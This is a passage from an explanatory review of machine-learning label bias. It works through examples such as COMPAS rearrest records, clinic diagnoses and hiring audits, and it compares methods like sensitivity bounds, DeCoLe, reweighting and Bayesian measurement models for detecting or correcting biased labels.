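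The researchers also picked the extra positive women at random, so no feature can predict who they are. With a third of men and a tenth of women labelled positive, about 26% of the women with negative labels become positives, and no model can be right about more than 77% of women, however many labels it has. More training can keep improving accuracy for men but has much less room to improve it for women. Part of the growing gap therefore comes from the simulation's design. If a real target depended on education or experience, a model might do better. Li and colleagues say they did not intend the target as a faithful estimate of skill or economic contribution.

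The tweets avoid that problem because people supplied both sets of labels, but the observed labels were a deliberate worst case. Li and colleagues argue that any bias left in the gold standard would make them underestimate the label bias. That is true if the gold standard and the workers err in the same direction, but not necessarily otherwise. The confidence intervals over the ten splits don't cover this uncertainty, because every split uses the same target.

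Later evidence supports the concern about collecting more data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared the effects of having too few training cases from a disadvantaged group and of changing some of the group's positive labels to negative. Changing the labels harmed fairness considerably more, and even a weak bias could have a sizeable effect. The comparison relies on original labels that the researchers could treat as correct, and an organisation with only biased records doesn't have such labels.

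Measured gaps can also change without any label bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues left their models unchanged and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, regardless of group. In every dataset, measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. An unexpected gap in test results is therefore weak evidence that the labels are worse for one group.

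### How much bias would change the conclusion

An analyst who doesn't know the error rates can still use sensitivity analysis to find how large they would have to be to overturn a result. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova apply this method to tools that predict reoffending but rely on records of rearrest.

To simplify, they assume that nobody is wrongly arrested and that the records are right for Black defendants, though they consider neither assumption realistic. They then suppose that a share α (alpha) of all white defendants reoffended without being rearrested. α can also represent how many more white than Black reoffenders escaped arrest. It is a share of the whole group, whereas π0 is a share of only the true positives.

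Take 100 invented white defendants. Police rearrest 40 of them, and a tool had rated 20 of those 40 as high risk. Of the 60 others, it had rated 15 as high risk. Now suppose that 10 of the 60 secretly reoffended, so α is 10%. The tool's true performance depends on how it had rated those ten:

| | Reoffenders rated low risk | Non-reoffenders rated high risk | Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend |
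|---|---|---|---|
| According to the records | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| All ten rated high risk | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| All ten rated low risk | 60% | 30% | 57% |

These are the most extreme possibilities. For the false negative rate (the first column), the general formula is

n / (r + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (n + α) / (r + α)

where r is the share of the group with a rearrest and n is the share with a rearrest whom the tool rated low risk. In the example, this gives 0.20/0.50 and 0.30/0.50.

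The researchers used this method to revisit a dispute about COMPAS, the commercial tool the dataset is named after. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Critics replied that such differences arise when one group has a higher rate of recorded reoffending. If the true rates were equal, one might expect the gaps to disappear.

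Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting α to 12%, which makes the rate for white defendants equal to the recorded rate for Black defendants. The gaps became larger for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between the two ratings.

Under the two assumptions, the gaps between groups in false negative and false positive rates can't both shrink, however many people escaped arrest. Among white defendants, COMPAS rated as high risk 52% of those whom police rearrested and 23% of those whom they didn't. Counting hidden reoffenders would lower the white false negative rate, and so narrow that gap, only if COMPAS had rated more than 52% of them as high risk. It would raise the white false positive rate, and so narrow the other gap, only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of them as high risk, which is incompatible with the first condition.

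Other results were much less certain. In the records, the AUC was about 0.69 for both races. With α at 5%, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With α at 12%, it could range from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

COMPAS also appeared equally calibrated for the two races, which its defenders considered the proper test of fairness. The tool would fail a standard statistical test of equal calibration if there were 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. It seems unlikely that they would all have the same score, but 30 would still be enough if the number at each score was at most a tenth of the number of white defendants rearrested at that score. The tool could fail a different test, which used logistic regression, with α at 4%, and would fail it with α at about 7% however the hidden reoffenders were distributed.

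The analysis can also cast doubt on apparent unfairness. A tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders, by far more than chance would explain. Yet the tool would have passed the calibration test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in the test data had reoffended without arrest and had the right mix of scores. The records would then have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. If more than about 13% of all white offenders had reoffended without arrest, the tool could be underestimating their risk. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records might therefore introduce a bias that the tool did not have.

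The worst cases are probably too pessimistic. When the researchers simulated plausible ways the chance of arrest might vary with a person's risk, the reoffenders who escaped arrest included people with both high and low scores. But the records alone can't rule out the extremes. Suppose everyone with a certain feature reoffends and 40% of them escape arrest, while police arrest all the reoffenders without that feature. If a tool rates everyone with the feature as high risk, and no one else, then every reoffender who escaped arrest was rated high risk.

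### Letting a computer find the range

Deriving such limits by hand is laborious and must be repeated for each new set of assumptions, so Fawkes and colleagues automated it. An analyst draws a causal graph, states any further assumptions and sets a limit on P(Ỹ ≠ Y*), the share of labels that are wrong. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure among all the causal models that match the records. For COMPAS, the program reproduced the limits that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand.

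The setting for the share of wrong labels limits total label error but can still allow large label bias. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, an overall limit of 5% would by itself allow half of that group's labels to be wrong. An analyst who has reason to believe that errors are spread more evenly across groups needs to add that as an assumption.

Fawkes and colleagues applied the program to 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research, with three types of model trained to satisfy various fairness measures. Even a few wrong labels could make a fairness result meaningless. Demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group, was the most robust because it doesn't use the labels. This also means it can't show whether the model selects the right people. Measures that compare false positive or false negative rates were less robust, and measures that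 compare how often people with a given prediction turn out to be positive were the most fragile.

Different data problems can add up. On the Adult census data, the researchers took a model trained to have equal error rates for both groups, then allowed for 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. Under those assumptions, the true gap in error rates could have been as large as the measure allows.

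Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic ones create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more one at a time, so the analyst can see which of them produces the conclusion.

### Choosing a model for the worst case

A developer faced with a range of possible answers still has to choose a model. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, which Heng-Chien Liou presented at a symposium during the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, takes a "minimax" approach. It considers the unbiased distributions that could have produced the biased labels and looks for the model whose worst result across them is best. Liou shows that this amounts to minimising the error on the observed labels minus a correction term with an explicit formula, so the model can be trained on biased data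 alone.

Suppose, for example, that 100 women at the clinic have the same symptoms and 40 of them have a diagnosis. The clinic must offer further tests to all of them or to none, and it considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If the diagnoses are right, testing everyone is a mistake for 60 women and testing nobody is a mistake for 40. If doctors miss half of all cases, 80 women have the disease, so testing everyone is a mistake for 20 and testing nobody is a mistake for 80. The worst result is 60 mistakes if the clinic tests everyone and 80 if it tests nobody, so under a minimax rule the clinic would test everyone.

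That decision depends on how much error the clinic considers possible. If doctors miss at most a fifth of cases, at most 50 of the women have the disease. Testing nobody then causes at most 50 mistakes, while testing everyone could still cause 60, so a clinic following the same rule would test nobody. The records fit both limits equally well, so the clinic needs another reason for choosing one.

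## What extra evidence or assumptions can reveal

The heart clinic could tell which of the two explanations of its records is right by giving a definitive test to 100 randomly chosen women without a diagnosis. The test would find no heart disease if doctors diagnose every case. If they miss two thirds of cases, 200 of every 900 undiagnosed women have heart disease, so the test would find about 22 cases.

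Several methods are designed to detect or correct label bias without everyone's true label. The recorded labels alone fit more than one explanation, so each method also needs either evidence from outside the records or an assumption about how the labels went wrong.

### A small gold-standard sample

The clinic needs only 100 tests because its two explanations predict very different results. If it were instead trying to tell whether doctors miss 10% or 20% of women's cases, 1.2% or 2.8% of undiagnosed women would have the disease, and telling these apart would take several hundred tests. The sample also has to be random. If doctors chose whom to test, they would probably leave out the women whose symptoms they tend to overlook.

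An organisation often has gold-standard labels only for cases other than those its labellers judged. A news platform, for example, might have professional fact-checkers' verdicts on last year's stories but only crowd workers' verdicts on this year's. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, use such a sample to rank labellers by how biased they are. They measure bias as the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that a labeller recognises, which is the same size as the gap in missed-positive rates.

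The method first trains a separate model to imitate each labeller. It then adjusts the models' cutoffs so that each model's number of positive predictions in each group is the same multiple, c, of the labeller's number of positive labels. Finally, it runs all the models on the gold-standard cases and compares their gaps.

If c is 0.8, for example, and a labeller recognises 95% of men's true positives and 75% of women's, the model should recognise 76% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but every labeller's gap shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The proof assumes that once we know a labeller's decision, also knowing the truth doesn't help us predict what the model will do.

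Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated labellers, using four public datasets and 400 gold-standard cases per group. They compared it with the usual shortcut, which is to rank labellers by the difference in how often they give each group a positive label. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| How the simulated labellers were biased | Model-based ranking | Ranking by share of positive labels |
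|---|---|---|
| They held one group to a stricter standard | 0.77 to 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| They chose the wrong members of one group, but the usual number | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.04 to 0.48 |

The shortcut worked well in the first case partly because the researchers gave both groups the same base rate. It was nearly useless in the second case, because a labeller who selects the right number of women looks fair even if they are the wrong women. The model-based method ranked the biases correctly in the second case but tended to underestimate their size.

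In both simulations, the labellers' biases followed a pattern that a model could learn. Errors without such a pattern can go undetected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women are truly positive, and a labeller misses 30 of them at random and wrongly picks 30 of the other 900. If the features reveal who is truly positive, the model gives those 100 women the highest scores, because 70% of them have a positive label, against about 3% of the rest. If the model can make 100 positive predictions, it picks exactly those women. A labeller who misses 30% of women's true positives and none of men's would then appear to have no bias.

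A ranking also does not show whether the best labeller is good enough. To find out, the platform would have to ask its labellers to judge some gold-standard cases.

### A second label

A second label can replace a gold standard if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, or if there is a separate reason to think it is unbiased, as with chronic conditions in the health-cost study. Suppose the clinic's doctors have diagnosed 100 of 1,000 women, and a screening programme independently identifies 120, with no false positives from either. If 40 women are on both lists, the doctors found a third of the cases that screening found. If they also found a third of all cases, their 100 diagnoses imply that 300 women have the disease.

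The calculation fails if doctors and screening overlook the same women. If 80 women were on both lists because both methods detect only the classic symptoms, the estimate would fall to 150, however many women with other symptoms were ill.

### Randomised audits

In a randomised audit, researchers send employers applications from invented people and assign the characteristic under study at random, so that on average the applicants differ in nothing else. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) reused an audit of age discrimination that Neumark, Burn and Button published in 2019. For that audit, researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in retail, administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, who were about 30, and 14% of the older ones, who were about 50 or 65.

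Qualifications can't explain this gap, because the researchers gave applicants of all ages comparable qualifications. The design also defines Y* as the decision the same employers would have made without discriminating by age, which is different from how well someone would do the job. Suppose employers reject everyone who has taken a career break, and career breaks are unrelated to skill. An audit that gave men and women the same career histories would find no discrimination. But if women in the real workforce have taken more career breaks, callbacks would still be biased as a measure of skill.

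The audit shows that callbacks are biased against older applicants, but not which decisions were wrong or how many. Sariola and colleagues assume that the total number of callbacks would have stayed the same. On the whole dataset, equalising the rates would then mean moving about 408 callbacks from younger to older applicants, so employers missed about 10% of the older applicants who deserved one. The audit is also consistent with the assumption that employers would otherwise have treated everyone as they treated younger applicants. In that case, about 1,186 older applicants should have had a callback and didn't, and the missed-positive rate is 25%.

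To choose which labels to change, the researchers trained a model to predict callbacks and compared its prediction for each résumé with its prediction for the same résumé at a different age. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age. By the same logic, they should have given callbacks to the rejected older applicants who would have gained most from being younger, but the algorithm as printed selects those who would have gained least, which may be a misprint. Either way, the choice of individuals is unreliable because the callback models were not much better than chance (AUC 0.58 to 0.59).

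The repaired labels gave the researchers a second way to test hiring models. They measured the gap in false positive rates, meaning the share of younger applicants without a deserved callback whom the model selects, minus the same share for older applicants. A positive gap favours the young. One remedy they tested is common in fairness research: deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. For one type of model, a random forest, the results were:

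| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Original | −3.1 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 |

On the original labels, the common remedy seems to overcorrect slightly and favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels the same model still favours younger ones. For a neural network, the gap in false positive rates on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, which is the "≈ 10%" disparity that the paper says standard measures hide. The 5-point gap is a separate figure that measures callbacks.

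The results change because repairing the labels changes which predictions count as errors. For example, selecting an older applicant whom employers had unfairly rejected is a false positive under the original labels but not under the repaired ones. The last row of the table deserves less weight than the others because the same method produced both the training and test labels, which gives that model an advantage.

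Randomisation makes equal callback rates a reasonable target, but ordinary hiring records lack it. To imitate such a record, Sariola and colleagues removed applicants until 90% of the younger group and 10% of the older group spoke Spanish, a skill that employers liked. The neural network trained on the equalised data then had a gap of −11 points on the original labels and 27 points on the repaired ones. However, the repair still forced callback rates to be equal, while an employer who valued Spanish and ignored age would now call back a larger share of the younger applicants. Some of the 27 points may therefore come from overcorrection.

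### Decoupled Confident Learning

Other methods need no new evidence, only an assumption about the errors. Decoupled Confident Learning, or DeCoLe, looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to decide which cases to delete. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues present it mainly as a way to decide which labels people should check. It needs only the features, the groups and the recorded labels:

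1. Train a separate model for each group to predict the recorded label, and use it to score members of the group whom it did not see in training.
2. Within each group, calculate the average score of people with a positive label (the upper threshold) and of people with a negative label (the lower threshold).
3. Flag every negative label whose score is at or above the group's upper threshold, and every positive label whose score is at or below its lower threshold.

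For example, suppose the features of the hundred invented students reveal who will succeed. A model trained on the mature students' records then gives a score of 0.6 to those who succeed and 0.1 to those who don't, because those are the shares with a positive label. The average score is 0.53 among the 14 students with a positive label and 0.25 among the 26 with a negative one. The ten wrong labels are the negative labels of eight students who score 0.6 and the positive labels of two who score 0.1.

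Each group needs its own thresholds. School-leavers who succeed score 0.9, so an upper threshold calculated from all hundred students would be 0.73. None of the eight mature students whose success went unrecorded would reach it. Confident Learning, the older method that DeCoLe builds on, uses the same thresholds for every group because it assumes that errors depend only on the true class.

Li and colleagues prove that DeCoLe finds all the wrong labels, given enough data, under three conditions. Errors must depend only on a person's true class and group. Both error rates must be below one half in every group, though in the simplest version of the proof they need only add up to less than one. And each person's score must equal the share of positive labels in their true class, or differ from it only within set limits.

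The last condition is the most demanding because the features must practically reveal the true label. Suppose 300 of the clinic's 1,000 women have a certain set of symptoms, and the only women with a diagnosis are 100 of those 300. The model scores the 300 women at 0.33 and the other 700 at zero, so DeCoLe flags the 200 women who have the symptoms but no diagnosis. All 200 flags are right if the symptoms always mean heart disease, but all are wrong if the symptoms mean heart disease a third of the time and doctors diagnosed every case. The records are identical in both cases, so DeCoLe can't distinguish between them.

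DeCoLe may flag nothing at all when a group's labels are shifted consistently. Suppose any student with a mark of 50 or more will succeed, but the university records mature students as successes only if they reach 70. Of 100 mature students, 50 have marks of at least 50, and 20 of those have marks below 70, so the missed-positive rate is 40%, which is below one half. But a model trained on these records learns the rule perfectly and gives mature students a score of 1 if their mark is at least 70 and 0 otherwise. The thresholds are therefore 1 and 0, every label agrees with its score, and DeCoLe flags none of the 20 errors. It would also miss the errors of labellers who always treated a certain coded insult as harmless.

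The method's simulated tests met the first two conditions by design. In one test, the records marked 40% of the minority's true positives as negative and 10% of the majority's true negatives as positive. The other error rates were 5%. DeCoLe found 82% of the wrong labels in the minority and 76% in the majority, while Confident Learning found 22% and 72%. The simulation also favored using a separate model for each group, because very different features predicted the outcome in each group and the shared model was too simple to fit both.

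The test on real data used social media posts collected by Kennedy and colleagues. The observed label was the answer to a single question about whether a post was hate speech. The gold standard excluded inconsistent raters and combined ratings on eight aspects, such as whether the post humiliated people or incited violence. Li and colleagues grouped the posts by the people attacked and compared DeCoLe with Confident Learning, another method called Co-Teaching, and random selection. DeCoLe found the largest share of wrong labels in every group except posts about men, where it came second. In every group, it was also the best at finding hate speech that had been labelled harmless.

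This is encouraging, since errors in real posts probably depend on more than class and group. But none of the four measures in the 2025 paper directly shows how many correct labels DeCoLe flags, which determines how much checking time it wastes. In the 2023 study, on posts about young adults and seniors, DeCoLe's flags were about as precise as Confident Learning's, and it found more of the errors. Both studies used the same collection and a gold standard based on human ratings, so mistakes that the raters shared could go unnoticed.

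### Assuming that the true labels are fair

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, rely on two assumptions rather than trying to find individual errors. The first is that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition the user chooses, such as equal base rates. The second is that whoever produced the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of unfairness allows. They measure closeness with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

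Together, these assumptions fix the form of the correction:

P(Y* = y | x) ∝ P(Ỹ = y | x) × exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Each cₖ expresses one fairness condition, and λₖ (lambda) sets the strength of the corresponding correction. For equal base rates, the formula means that within each group, the true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds times a constant.

The algorithm finds the constant by trial and error. It trains a model and checks whether a group gets too few positive predictions. If so, it gives more weight to that group's positive examples and less to its negative ones, then trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except for a change in how often each kind of person appears in the data.

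Among the mature students, 35% have a positive label. Multiplying each student's odds of a positive label by about 2.3 raises the expected share to 50%, the same as for the school-leavers. A recorded chance of 20% becomes 37%, and one of 80% becomes 90%, while the true figures in the table of students are 40% and 80%. The correction brings the estimate much closer to the true figure for students with low scores but moves it further away for those with high scores, because the errors in the table don't multiply everyone's odds by the same amount.

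If the recorded 50% and 35% were correct, the algorithm would calculate the same weights and make accurate probabilities wrong.

In the most direct test, Jiang and Nachum changed a random 20% of the training labels in a standard set of handwritten digits to "2". Ordinary training on these labels gave 88.2% accuracy on the true test labels. Their method gave 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels. But they had specified in advance that 10% of the digits should be twos, and an organisation with biased records seldom knows the equivalent figure. The test also involved no social groups.

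Their other tests used common fairness datasets and judged the models on the recorded labels. On the Adult census data, the method reduced the violation of equal selection rates from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The method can therefore impose the chosen condition, but we can't tell from these figures whether it brought the predictions closer to the truth, because a model that corrected biased labels would also appear to make more errors.

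The choice of fairness condition matters even when the groups truly have equal base rates. In Blum and Stangl's one-sided labelling model, equal opportunity and a similar form of reweighting both work well, but equalized odds fails. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of them truly positive, and 30% of group B's positives are recorded as negatives. A perfect model would then appear to have a false positive rate of 23% in group B (150 of 650 recorded negatives) and zero in group A. Equalized odds requires these rates to match, so it rules out the perfect model.

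### Error rates from other studies

Another study may already have measured the label errors in each group. If 10% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have a diabetes diagnosis, but doctors miss 16% of cases among the insured and 29% among the uninsured, the true rates are about 12% and 14%.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) build this kind of knowledge into a model that predicts each person's risk. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for every unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it with data. Theirs gives each person an unobserved severity of diabetes. A person has the disease if their severity passes one threshold and is diagnosed if it passes a second, higher threshold, which is higher for the uninsured than for the insured. They assumed no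 false positives and set the thresholds to match a published estimate of undiagnosed diabetes in the United States, which gave the 16% and 29% used above.

The test used a national health survey that had also measured people's blood sugar, which revealed the undiagnosed cases. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made this worse for the uninsured. The Bayesian model's predicted risks were close to the measured rates for both insured and uninsured people. These more accurate risks were its main benefit. Overall accuracy changed little, with the Bayesian model classifying 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on measured disease.

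The conditions were favourable for this correction because the published estimate covered the same country and nearly the same years as the survey. The correction also accounts only for insurance. If doctors miss more cases among insured Black patients than among insured White patients, for example, the model will still underestimate the Black patients' risk.

When there is no such estimate, the answer depends on the prior. Mikhaeil and colleagues also simulated arrests, which depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Only the total association between neighbourhood and arrests, α + βγ, can be estimated from the data. Here α is the direct effect of policing, β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, and γ is how strongly arrests follow behaviour. If the total is 0.5, β could be zero and α 0.5, or β could be 0.2, γ 0.4 and α 0.42. The model predicted well when its priors for β and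 γ were centred on the true values. When the prior for β was centred on the wrong value, the predictions were systematically wrong by neighbourhood. The researchers conclude that predictions of true crime rates depend on untestable assumptions.

Even so, a Bayesian model has an advantage over ordinary training, which in effect assumes that the labels are right. An analyst can vary the prior to see how much the predictions change, or use a wide prior so that the predictions reflect the uncertainty.

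### Warning signs in the data

Two recent proposals look for warning signs in the labels without outside evidence. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements of how much a dataset suffers from underrepresentation, label bias and proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. The researchers call the profile a proof of concept and report that, on popular fairness datasets, it helped predict the risk of discriminatory results and whether fairness methods would be useful.

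Experiments on label bias in seven datasets changed a share f of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. There, f = 0 means only that no bias was added to the original labels. In the version of the Adult data used, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. The original labels could already have an f of about 64% if the construct is skill and the sexes are equally skilled, or zero if the construct is income. The dataset's profile would be the same in both cases, so it can identify a dataset that deserves investigation but can't show whether its labels are biased.

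The image-segmentation audit by Parikh and colleagues (2026) uses a model's confident predictions in place of true outlines. Suppose each tumour covers 100 pixels, and 30% of one group's outlines cover only 80 of them. If the model learns the correct edge from the other 70%, the signed measure is −0.2 for each outline that is too small and −0.06 on average for the group, which correctly suggests that experts outline too little of the tumour. If all the group's outlines are too small, the model will probably learn to draw small ones. Its predictions then match the labels and the measure is zero, although the bias is worse. The measure can also be nonzero because the model is wrong about one group's images. Parikh and colleagues therefore warn that their measures indicate only possible bias.

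### The methods compared

| Method | What it adds to the records | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gold-standard sample | Reliable labels for some of the same people | Each group's error rates, within a margin | Small biases need large samples, and the standard may itself be biased |
| Ranking labellers | Reliable labels for other cases | Which labellers are more biased than others | It can miss errors that the features don't predict |
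| Second label | A label whose errors are unrelated to the first label's | How many cases the first label misses | Both labels may overlook the same people |
| Randomised audit | Random assignment of the group | Whether the group itself affects decisions | It doesn't show which decisions were wrong or whether they reflect ability |
| DeCoLe | An assumption that errors depend only on class and group, and that features reveal the class | Which labels to check first | It flags correct labels when outcomes are hard to predict, and misses consistent shifts |
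| Reweighting | An assumption that the true labels meet a fairness condition | What a model would predict if that were so | It distorts accurate labels if the condition is false |
| Bayesian measurement model | Outside knowledge of the errors | Corrected risks and their uncertainty | It inherits any mistakes in that knowledge |
| Data Bias Profile | No outside evidence | Which datasets deserve investigation | It can't separate label bias from real differences |
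| Segmentation audit | An assumption that the model's confident predictions are right | Possible bias and its direction | It misses errors that the model has learned |
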